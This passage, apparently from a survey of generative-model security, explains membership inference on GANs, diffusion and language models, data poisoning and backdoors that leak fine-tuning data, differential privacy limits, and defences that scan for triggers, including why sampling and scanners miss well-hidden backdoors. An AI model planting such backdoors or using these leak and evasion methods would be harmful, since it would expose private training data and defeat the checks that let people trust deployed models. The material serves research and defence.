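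The even odds in the game also make the attack look more useful than it may be in practice. Suppose it detects 7% of members with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If half of the candidates are members, about 99% of its positive answers are correct. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the share falls to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.07}{0.01 \times 0.07 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 41\%$$

### Running the attack on a GAN

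A classifier usually reports how confident it is in a label, and it tends to be more confident about examples from its training data. A GAN's generator returns an image with no such score. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017), the first study of membership inference on generative models, used the discriminator's score instead. A discriminator that overfits gives the training images higher scores than other real images. The attacker scores every candidate with the discriminator and labels the top $n$ as members, where $n$ is the size of the training set.

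Hayes and colleagues trained GANs on a random 10% of a dataset and then tried to identify that 10%, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. With access to the discriminator of a DCGAN, a common GAN design, they identified every training image for both face photographs and CIFAR-10. BEGAN, another design, leaked much less, and their guesses on CIFAR-10 were 19% correct.

An attacker without access to the target's discriminator can train a new GAN on the target's output and use the new GAN's discriminator to infer membership. This attack was right 40% of the time for faces and 37% for CIFAR-10. When the training set contained only the ten people with the most photographs, accuracy rose to 63%, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

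The weaker version matters more in practice because developers normally discard the discriminator after training. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025) gives a reason to do so, warning that a discriminator can reveal members of the training set even when the generator has not overfitted.

Hayes and colleagues also tried measuring how far each candidate was, on average, from the generated images, but this did no better than chance. An average over many samples probably says more about how typical a picture is than about whether the generator has memorised it. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, used the distance to the nearest generated sample instead:

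$$d_G(x) = \min_{i}\, L\big(x, G(z_i)\big)$$

where $L$ measures the difference between two images. A generator that has memorised $x$ should produce something very close to it. However, any generator can come close to a plain face on a blank background, and none will come close to a cluttered scene. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a reference GAN, $G_r$, on other data and subtracted its distance:

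$$d_G(x) - d_{G_r}(x)$$

A low value means that the target generator reproduces the picture unusually well, which suggests that the picture was in its training data.

The attack achieved an AUC above 0.95, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, against two GAN designs trained on up to 512 CelebA images. It weakened as the training set grew. *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) likewise describes the attack as accurate for fewer than 1,000 images and less effective on large datasets.

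An attacker who can choose the noise vector can search for the one that best reproduces $x$ instead of waiting for a close match. This made the attack significantly more accurate on every GAN tested, so a service that lets users supply their own noise makes membership inference easier.

### Language models

Diffusion and language models give an attacker a more direct signal, the training loss on the record in question. But some sentences are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. LiRA, one of the strongest attacks, corrects for this by training many reference models, some with the record and some without. It fits a normal distribution to the losses in each group and compares how well the two explain the target model's loss $\ell$:

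$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}})}{p(\ell \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}})}$$

A large $\Lambda$ points to membership.

Few people can afford to train one large language model, let alone dozens. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to test how well LiRA could perform. When models were trained for one pass through a dataset of the usual size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model's AUC was 0.553, though AUC didn't fall steadily with size.

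Some earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.8 with attacks that needed much less compute. These studies used text from before a model's training cutoff as members and later text as non-members, so an attack could score well by detecting newer topics. In properly controlled tests, those attacks often did barely better than guessing.

Repeating training data makes membership inference much easier. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Developers often fine-tune on a small private dataset for several passes, so those records are probably at more risk than the web pages used in pretraining.

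Even LiRA's better results may overstate the danger. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA lost much of its advantage when developers took standard precautions against overfitting, which did not reduce the models' accuracy. It also found that LiRA's precision against these models fell well below its near-perfect level when few candidates were members. The small set of records LiRA flagged most confidently also changed between runs.

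### How the two attacks differ

| | Membership inference | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training | During training or on the finished weights, and again to deliver the trigger |
| What the attacker needs | A candidate record and the model's output | Influence over the data, training or weights, and a way to get the trigger into the input |
| What suffers | The secrecy of the training data | The model's correct behaviour |
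| What counts as success | Better guesses than chance | The target output when triggered and normal output otherwise |

Membership inference tries to distinguish between two possible models, one trained with a given record and one trained without it. A backdoor makes a single model treat two kinds of input differently. A generator that returned exact copies of its training images would reveal every member of its training set without containing a backdoor. Conversely, Rawat and colleagues' ReD attack needs only a trained generator to plant a backdoor, so the attacker need not know anything about the training records.

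Membership inference and backdoors also tend to suit different attackers. A supplier who trained a model already knows what was in the data and has nothing to infer. If a customer then fine-tunes the model on private records, the supplier has a reason to infer what those records contain, and the two attacks can be combined.

### Mislabelled copies

*Truth Serum* studied whether an attacker who can add training examples can make other people's records easier to detect in the training data. The attacker needs the original record's presence to make as much difference to the model as possible. Adding correct copies of the record would do the opposite, because the model would then fit it well whether or not the original was present.

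Tramèr and colleagues first show how to do this with a simple classifier that labels a picture by a majority vote of the most similar training pictures. Suppose it uses the three most similar, and the attacker wants to know whether a picture of a ship is in the data. The attacker can always find out by adding three pictures and then having the classifier label the original. The three are an exact copy labelled "ship", an exact copy labelled "frog", and a slightly altered copy also labelled "frog". If the original is in the data, it and the two exact copies are the closest, and "ship" wins by two to one. If it is not, the altered copy gets the third vote and "frog" wins.

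Neural networks don't break ties so neatly, but mislabelled copies of an image still make it easier to tell whether a model trained on the original. Tramèr and colleagues picked 250 CIFAR-10 images and added up to 16 copies of each to the training data, giving every copy of an image the same wrong label. With eight copies, LiRA's detection rate rose from 7% to 59% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. For one image of a ship, a model trained without mislabelled copies was at least 99.98% confident in the right label whether or not it had trained on the original. With 16 mislabelled copies, its confidence in the right label was between 0.4% and 28.5% when the original was present and never above 2.4% when it was absent.

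Their explanation is that outliers are the easiest records to detect because they affect the model most, and the mislabelled copies turn an ordinary record into an outlier by making its correct label look like a mistake. Poisoning helped most with the pictures that were hardest to detect. For the hardest 5%, four copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%, while the rate for the easiest 5%, which was 73% without poison, changed little.

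This is data poisoning without a trigger. It visibly lowers accuracy when the attacker targets many records. Poisoning all 250 targets at once reduced accuracy from 92% to 88%.

### Triggered copies

A backdoor normally leaves clean accuracy alone, so it might give the attacker the same advantage without that cost. Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues (2023), in *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?*, tested this on CIFAR-10 classifiers. They used *BadNets* and three backdoors designed to be harder to detect, TaCT, LIRA and IBD. (The LIRA backdoor has nothing to do with the LiRA membership attack.) These are the results with 250 poisoned images:

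| Model | Clean accuracy | Backdoor's attack success rate | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 90.9% | – | 58.3% |
| Truth Serum | 85.9% | – | 86.1% |
| BadNets | 90.9% | 94.7% | 56.7% |
| TaCT | 90.8% | 80.5% | 51.9% |
| LIRA | 43.5% | 16.5% | 50.1% |
| IBD | 71.2% | 15.8% | 55.9% |

None of the backdoors made membership inference more accurate. With *BadNets*, the share of correct guesses fell slightly as the number of poisoned images increased, reaching 53.7% with 4,000 poisoned images.

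Goto and colleagues explain the result by looking at activity inside the networks. After Truth Serum, the target images were outliers among the training images, but after the backdoor attacks they remained inliers. This makes sense because the network can associate the wrong label with the trigger. It can learn to label a ship with a stamp as a frog without becoming less confident that a ship without one is a ship. The original picture doesn't conflict with what the network learns from the stamped ones, so its presence in the training set makes little difference.

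The convincing evidence for this finding comes mainly from *BadNets* and TaCT, though, on one dataset and with an attacker who could only add training images. LIRA and IBD ruined the classifiers' accuracy, and their triggers worked little more often than the 10% expected by chance, so these experiments did not test working backdoors. Goto and colleagues used far fewer triggered images than the two methods need, and they acknowledge that results might differ at better accuracy. IBD's trigger never worked. With 4,000 poisoned images, LIRA reached an attack success rate of 70% and membership guesses were still no better than chance, but clean accuracy was only 68%.

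### Leaks from language and diffusion models

Language models have no labels to falsify, so Tramèr and colleagues falsified the text that follows a passage instead. They trained small models on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text, plus an inserted passage followed by a secret six-digit number. The attacker adds many copies of the same passage followed by zeros, so the model assigns high probability to the wrong continuation and the single true one stands out.

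Without poison, the attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the secret number among a million possibilities. With 64 poisoned passages, the median fell to 230. For that result, the attacker must also choose the text that precedes the secret, for example by sending the victim a strange message just before the victim types the number. When the attacker could only add false continuations, the average leak rose from 7.4 to 9.2 bits. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses, so this reduced the guesses needed by a factor of about 3.5.

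The outlier method therefore works on at least one kind of generator. The evidence on triggers in diffusion models is less direct. Pan and colleagues stamped a pattern on mislabelled training pictures, choosing either random pictures or ones with near-copies elsewhere in the training set. They measured how closely the generated images resembled their nearest training images. Among the 200 closest matches, similarity scores rose from mostly below 0.3 to much higher values when the duplicated pictures were stamped. Even a score of 0.3 meant a striking resemblance.

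This shows that poisoning can increase copying, but it isn't a membership attack, because whoever stamps a picture already has it. An attacker would gain something only if the effect also exposed pictures they had never seen, which Pan and colleagues didn't test.

### A poisoned starting point

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, study a supplier who tampers with a model before a customer fine-tunes it on private data. The supplier has a list of records that might be in that data and wants to learn which ones are. Before release, the supplier trains the model to minimise

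$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} \pm (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{listed}}$$

The first term, the average loss on ordinary data, keeps the model useful. The second is the average loss on the listed records. For CLIP, which the customer turns into an image classifier, Wen and colleagues used the minus sign, so the model starts with a very high loss on the listed images. Fine-tuning then lowers the loss on those in the customer's data, while it stays high on the rest.

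For language models, the attack worked better with the plus sign, which makes the model memorise every listed record before fine-tuning. This resembles adding correct copies, a strategy that *Truth Serum* rejects, but the order of training changes the outcome. Fine-tuning strengthens the model's memory of the records in the customer's data and lets the others fade. If the copies were in the same training run as the private data, the model would remember every record equally well.

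The table gives detection rates at a false alarm rate of 1%. GPT-Neo is a small open language model, and the records listed for it contained personal details such as names and addresses. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, and QLoRA also stores the model at low precision.

| Model and fine-tuning method | Clean starting model | Poisoned starting model |
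|---|---|---|
| CLIP on ImageNet, all weights | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo, all weights | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| GPT-Neo, LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-Neo, 8-bit QLoRA | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-Neo, 4-bit QLoRA | 1.6% | 4.9% |

The poisoned language model predicted ordinary text as well as the clean one, so a customer would see no warning. The attack also exposed records that were not on the list, with a detection rate of 66.4%. However, each personal record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which makes memorisation easier. The protection from QLoRA also matters because many customers use cheaper methods like it.

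In this attack, the supplier plants a weakness that takes effect when the customer trains on a listed record, and the attacker then runs ordinary membership inference. Despite its name, the attack doesn't involve a trigger in the model's input.

### A backdoor that returns private data

In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built an attack that has a trigger and needs no list of records. The supplier trains a language model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a query from its training data that begins with a given word, or by refusing if there is no such query. The supplier uses only their own data at this stage.

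A customer then fine-tunes the model on private queries and answers and makes it available to users. When the supplier sends the secret instruction, the model now repeats the customer's queries instead of the supplier's. Zhang and colleagues argue that the first stage teaches the model a general link between the instruction and whatever queries it has learned, and that this link survives fine-tuning.

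In the best result under practical conditions, the attack recovered 76.3% of 5,000 private queries word for word. The figure rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries began with each. In one test of 7-billion-parameter models, the secret instruction recovered 39.6% of the queries from a backdoored model, compared with 9.1% from a clean one, which also leaks some of its training data.

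Several conditions have to hold:

- The customer must build on the attacker's model and let the attacker query the result, at least through an ordinary chat service.
- Fine-tuning must train the model to predict the queries as well as the answers. Several popular software packages did this by default, but a customer who trains only on the answers should remove the main source of the leak.
- The attacker must be able to send a great many requests. Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 samples for each opening word and considered up to 300 words, which could mean 600,000 requests. The 94.9% result took about a million. A service that limits or monitors repeated requests could make this much harder.

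The samples also include many false or partly correct queries. When the attacker used real opening words, on average only 20% to 50% of each response matched a true query. A customer would have trouble finding the backdoor by asking the model for its training data, because the secret instruction can be nonsense. A model trained with a nonsense instruction output 35.9% of the queries in response to that instruction and 6.2% in response to a plain request.

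This attack depends on the model being generative. A language model can write out a sentence, whereas a classifier would have to leak it through labels that each carry very little information. The backdoor's target distribution is also unusual because the customer supplies its contents later, so the attacker doesn't know them in advance.

### Why the results disagree

Goto and colleagues' conclusion that backdoors don't help membership inference doesn't apply to every backdoor. The attacker's purpose and control over training explain this better than the difference between classifiers and generators, since Wen and colleagues' attack also worked on an image classifier. *BadNets* forces a wrong label on triggered images, and any effect on privacy would be accidental. The other two attacks train the model specifically to leak information about its training data. A backdoor that makes a GAN draw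 a stop sign in response to a noise trigger is more like *BadNets*, so it probably wouldn't reveal much about the training data either, though none of these studies tested one.

Membership inference can help a backdoor attacker too. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model and a server combines their updates. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025) used a similar test in *Stealth by Conformity* to tell whether the server had accepted a poisoned update. Defenders can also exploit memorisation by searching a language model's memorised text for triggers.

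### Differential privacy

Both attacks depend on a few training records having a large effect on the model, so limiting that effect could in principle protect against both. Differential privacy does this by adding randomness to training. A training procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

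With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e \approx 2.7$. This limits membership inference. An attacker who answers "member" for 0.1% of non-members can do so for at most 0.27% of members. In the coin-toss game, the attacker can win at most $e/(1+e) \approx 73\%$ of the time. The guarantee holds for every dataset, including one that contains mislabelled copies.

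The protection against poisoning is much weaker because an attacker can add more than one record. Each record can contribute another factor of $e^\varepsilon$, so for $k$ records the limit is

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

Suppose a clean training run has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that responds to the attacker's trigger. Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$, one poisoned record can raise this chance to at most 2.7 in a million. Ten can raise it by a factor of up to $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, to about 2.2%, and with 14 the upper limit exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. Because these are upper limits, ten poisoned records won't necessarily succeed, but the guarantee is already weak. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to backdoor a language model, and keeping the total factor at 2.7 for that many would require an $\varepsilon$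 of 0.004.

In practice, developers usually apply differential privacy by capping the size of each example's gradient, the adjustment it would make to the model, and adding random noise. This gives a slightly weaker guarantee that allows a small probability of failure. It can also make the model much less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model this way on 5,000 mathematics problems, the average match between extracted and real queries fell from 50.9% to about 1%, but accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. The leak shrank even with $\varepsilon = 100$, where the formal limit is meaningless, so part of the protection probably came from the model learning very little.

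Tramèr and colleagues tried a less demanding substitute that caps each example's loss without adding noise. A moderate cap weakened the effect of the mislabelled copies but did little against membership inference without poisoning. A much tighter cap reduced membership inference without poisoning almost to chance, but accuracy fell from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still raise the detection rate up to threefold.

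Differential privacy also depends on the honesty of whoever trains on the private records. A customer who fine-tunes a suspicious model can apply it to protect their own records, whatever the supplier did earlier. But a customer who receives a finished model can't tell from its outputs whether the supplier added the noise. Even a genuine guarantee doesn't rule out later tampering. Someone could train a generator with differential privacy and then use ReD to add a backdoor without touching the private data again. The privacy guarantee would still hold, but the generator would also produce the attacker's image on demand.

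## Finding and removing backdoors in generative models

A company that downloads a trained generator has the weights, but usually not the training data or any idea of what an attacker might have wanted. Defences for classifiers deal with this by trying every label in turn or by monitoring accuracy on clean data. A generator has no short list of labels or accuracy score, so its defenders need other signs of tampering.

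### Two defences built for classifiers

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019, works backwards from the label to the trigger. For each label $y$, the defender searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that make the classifier $F$ give that label to any clean image $x$:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(y,\ F((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta)\big)\big] + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

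The mask determines which pixels the pattern replaces, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, and the last term keeps the mask small. Making a clean digit classifier call every image a 7 takes a large change. If an attacker has taught the classifier to answer 7 whenever it sees a small stamp, the search will find a small mask. If nine of the ten labels' masks cover between 85 and 104 pixels and the tenth covers 9, the tenth label is probably the attacker's target.

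This method assumes that the defender can list every possible target, so it fails for generators. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such searches are difficult in language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A target phrase of five tokens has $32{,}000^5 \approx 3\times10^{22}$ possible values, and nobody can list every distribution of images. The size of the trigger is also less informative when the input is noise, because an attacker can use an ordinary draw of the noise as the trigger.

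Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, removes a backdoor without finding the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the classifier, ranks the neurons in a late layer by their average activity and deletes the least active ones until accuracy starts to fall. A little more training on clean data then restores the lost accuracy. The method assumes that the backdoor relies on neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, and that the defender can use accuracy to decide when to stop pruning.

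Rawat and colleagues tried the pruning step on their MNIST generators, ranking neurons by their activity on 10,000 ordinary noise vectors. When they removed half of the activations in one layer, the ordinary digits changed little. The trigger no longer produced a faithful devil's face in generators attacked with TrAIL, ReD or ReX, but BAAAN's backdoor still worked. They had no accuracy score, so they judged the damage by comparing the pruned generator's images with those of the suspect generator.

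Results for language models are also mixed. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models and pruned them in several ways. Removing half of the attention heads reduced the success rate of a backdoor that switches off refusals from 21% to about 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers reduced it to about 7%. But the pruned models lost about a quarter of their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which is a heavy loss for a customer.

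Pruning failed against a backdoor that makes the model answer in a hostile tone. Removing half of the same components cut the backdoor's success rate from 46% to 26%, but general ability fell almost as much. With 90% removed, the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while the MMLU score dropped to the level of guessing. Another language model judged the tone, and some of that rise may come from it rating garbled text as hostile. The idle-neuron assumption holds for some backdoors but not others, and a defender doesn't know in advance which kind is present.

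### Why sampling misses the trigger

A defender could also generate many images and look for odd ones. Some odd images must exist if the triggers lie within the range of ordinary noise, the generator is continuous, and every target is at least $\varepsilon$ away from all normal data (Rawat and colleagues, Proposition 2).

Because the generator is continuous, every noise vector in some small ball around a trigger $z^*$ gives an image less than $\varepsilon$ from the target. None of these images can be normal. Since $z^*$ lies within the range of ordinary noise, a randomly drawn noise vector has a positive probability of landing in the ball and producing an abnormal image.

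The proposition doesn't say how far above zero. Rawat and colleagues give an example with 128 random numbers in which every number in the trigger is positive. Suppose training went so badly for the attacker that *every* vector of 128 positive numbers gives an odd image. This region is one orthant, the counterpart of a quadrant in 128 dimensions. Each number has a one-in-two chance of being positive, so the probability of hitting it is

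$$2^{-128} \approx 3\times10^{-39}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing one odd image, the defender would need about $3/2^{-128} \approx 10^{39}$ samples. At a billion images a second, this would take more than $10^{22}$ years. A real attacker would aim for a much smaller region.

The proposition doesn't apply if the attacker supplies a noise distribution with gaps and places the trigger in one. Rawat and colleagues therefore treat an unusual noise distribution from a supplier as a warning sign. The proposition also doesn't cover targets that overlap the normal data, such as a biased selection of faces.

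### Three ways to inspect a GAN

Rawat and colleagues tested two kinds of output inspection on the generators with the hidden devil's face icon. In one, they drew a million samples and recorded the squared distance between the icon and the closest image. In the other, they used gradient descent from five random starting points to search for noise that would reproduce the icon.

| Attack | Closest of a million, MNIST | Closest of a million, CIFAR-10 | Found by search, MNIST | Found by search, CIFAR-10 |
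|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,820.4 | 1,078.2 | 820.6 | 263.2 |
| BAAAN | 1,824.3 | 337.3 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| TrAIL | 882.0 | 857.1 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| ReD | 1,814.1 | 1,069.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 1,814.1 | 1,078.2 | 815.5 | 362.5 |

None of the million-sample tests produced anything that looked like the icon. A defender might have been suspicious of the lower distances for TrAIL and for BAAAN on CIFAR-10, but only if they had a clean generator for comparison and knew which image to measure against.

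The search recovered the icon almost perfectly from every GAN except those attacked with ReX. Rawat and colleagues suspect that ReX's separate blocks of weights leave the search with almost no gradient to follow. They found a search that worked better, but it requires knowing which weights the attacker added. In a smaller generator, a variational autoencoder, the ordinary search found the icon even after a ReX attack.

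These results make the search look more effective than it would be in practice, because it started with the attacker's target. A defender who suspects offensive images could use a collection of them as targets, but few people would think to test a face generator for stop signs. A defender with no target in mind can search for outputs that are far from typical ones, but Pasquini and colleagues' work suggests that this would also turn up odd images in generators without backdoors.

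Inspecting the weights catches different attacks. It reveals two generators joined by a switch, which no practical amount of sampling can find, and the blocks of zeros that ReX leaves in small GANs. Unusually large bias values can point to an extreme trigger. ReD keeps the original structure, so inspection reveals little. In StyleGAN, even the layer added with ReX looked normal, so the search was apparently the only way to find the backdoor. A defender therefore needs all three tests, and a StyleGAN buyer who can't guess the target may still miss the backdoor.

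### Signals in diffusion models

Defences for diffusion models mostly rely on side effects of particular attacks. Elijah uses the shift that a noise trigger causes in the network's prediction, such as the extra $r$ term in BadDiffusion. It searches for a shift in the input noise that moves the average prediction by a fixed proportion of that shift. It then checks whether the shifted noise produces suspiciously similar images and, if so, fine-tunes the model to treat shifted noise like ordinary noise.

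TERD also reconstructs the trigger and can then screen incoming noise. If a noise vector fits a distribution centred on the trigger better than the ordinary one, the software rejects it. This works well for conspicuous triggers, but TooBad's trigger, if simply added to standard noise, moves it by no more than about 3.7 standard deviations. Even a defender who knew it exactly would misjudge at least

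$$\Phi(-3.7/2) \approx 3\%$$

of both ordinary and triggered noise with the cutoff halfway between them, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

T2IShield checks prompts for triggers using attention maps, which show how strongly each word affects each part of the picture. Some triggers make the maps for all the words look alike. UFID makes small changes to the input, generates several images and checks whether they are too similar. Both signals make sense when the trigger forces one fixed image. UFID should be much weaker against a backdoor that changes only the style or the share of women in the images, because the images would still vary.

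Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark with nine attacks and four defences: Elijah, TERD, T2IShield and a method that slightly alters the prompt to break a trigger. They also examined the attention maps that T2IShield uses to detect backdoors. The maps for different words clearly looked alike in a version of VillanDiffusion that returns a fixed image, but remained distinct in EvilEdit, which they used to replace a dog with a cat. The similarity T2IShield looks for therefore depends on the attacker's target.

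Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor relies on neurons that are idle on clean inputs, which fits some diffusion models better than others. In a model attacked with BadDiffusion, a few neurons were far more active on triggered noise than on clean noise during the early steps. In a backdoored text-to-image model, the differences in activity were spread more evenly across neurons.

The benchmark's attack results show which targets are easiest to spot. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, judged how often the target appeared in the generated images and how much of the rest of the prompt the images still matched. The BadT2I attack fine-tunes the diffusion network.

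| Attack | Target | Target appears | Rest of the prompt preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Cat instead of dog | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| EvilEdit | Cat instead of dog | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| BadT2I | Cat instead of dog | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| Rickrolling | Black-and-white photo | 96.3% | 65.9% |
| BadT2I | Black-and-white photo | 91.3% | 90.7% |
| BadT2I | Small picture in the corner | 99.6% | 89.7% |

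Software that compares pictures with prompts should catch the first attack easily, because almost nothing from the prompt appears in the picture. BadT2I's black-and-white photographs would be harder to catch, because they match the rest of the request. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) attributes the lack of effective defences to this variety of targets. Attackers also have the advantage of speed, as EvilEdit took 17 seconds.

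### Recovering triggers from language models

Backdoored language models sometimes reveal their triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that these models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. Their scanner uses this memorisation to look for triggers without searching the whole vocabulary.

It starts by giving the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues with text that often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings and collects the strings that recur. It then puts short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores each candidate $x$:

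$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

Here $P$ is a set of prompts and the Greek letters are weights. The attention term is low when the prompt's tokens take little information from the candidate, as happens when the model processes a trigger separately. The entropy term is low when the output becomes predictable. The divergence term is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

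Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 41 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, that were backdoored to repeat a hostile sentence after a trigger. It detected 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models backdoored to write insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still raise no alarms about one time in eighteen. Even a 1% rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms across the 2 million models on Hugging Face.

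The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or target until the last step, when the defender has to choose what kind of change to measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured repeated text to detect the hostile sentence and used a program that finds security flaws to detect the vulnerable code. The defender would have to think of another measure to detect a backdoor that makes job references slightly colder.

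BAIT, an earlier scanner, reconstructs the target phrase instead of the trigger. In a backdoored model, each token of the phrase strongly predicts the next, so the defender can try each possible first token rather than every possible phrase. This reduces $3\times10^{22}$ possibilities to about 32,000 starting points, but the method works only if the backdoor always produces the same phrase. BAIT detected 77% of the backdoored Llama models, compared with 83% for Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner.

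Scanners also benefit when a backdoor responds to inexact versions of its trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited because an attacker could train the model to ignore partial or altered triggers.

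A backdoored model may not memorise its poisoned training text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model that quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessive about Harry Potter. The *BackdoorLLM* benchmark (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also includes attacks that alter a model's weights or internal states, which may leave no poisoned text to recover.

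Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, which avoids the need for memorised text. The copy never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts near the trigger. They ranked 518 groups of test prompts by this difference and scored the top ten on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking. The score was 0.74 for the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.34 for a standard backdoor with a fixed trigger, both far above the 0.01 expected by chance. However, they had deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, which an auditor with no suspicions might not include.

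A defender who knows the harmful behaviour may still fail to find the trigger. Hughes and colleagues gave the defender this knowledge and used gradient searches to look for prompts that caused the behaviour. The searches never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that get around a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

Simply trying about 24,000 single tokens did better, ranking the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests. However, the researchers had made sure the trigger was among the candidates, and this approach can't cover longer phrases. In one safety filter, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so its top ranking was uninformative.

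Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed them in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also describes triggers as difficult to detect when they vary or depend on features of the text. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

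Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor without identifying it. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and that adversarial training, which trains the model on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoor harder to detect. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites better results from training that perturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts.

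### Checking the distribution

*Position: Generative Distributional Integrity against Backdoor Attacks*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that defenders should protect the model's output distribution instead of looking for particular patterns. It names two threats, tampered models in the supply chain and contaminated synthetic data, and calls for "cross-modal certification and parameter-level verification".

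Monitoring the distribution makes sense for synthetic data because the attacks described in *Data-Chain Backdoor* and by Luo and colleagues both change the ordinary samples that a customer can measure.

It can't reveal a well-hidden trigger in a supplied model. Suppose a backdoored generator $G^*$ gives the same output as an honest $G$ except in a trigger region with probability $p$. Feed both generators the same $n$ random noise vectors. Their outputs will be identical unless at least one vector lands in that region, and so

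$$\Pr[\text{the two sets of outputs differ}] \le np$$

No statistical test can do better than this limit, even if the defender knows the honest distribution exactly. With a million samples and the orthant from Rawat and colleagues' example, the limit is about $3\times10^{-33}$.

Cross-modal certification could mean checking that images match their prompts. If someone used the trigger, this check would catch a backdoor that produces a cat when the prompt asks for a dog. It would miss the bald president in Naseh and colleagues' attack, because the backdoor hardly changed how well the image matched the prompt. The defender would then have to examine the model's parameters, and there is a theoretical limit to what that can achieve.

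### Backdoors that no test can find

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant backdoors in classifiers that no efficient test will detect. One result applies when users can query a model but can't see its weights. The altered classifier checks whether fine details of the input form a valid digital signature, and changes its answer if they do. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The argument doesn't rely on labels, so the same check could work on a signature hidden in a generator's prompt or noise.

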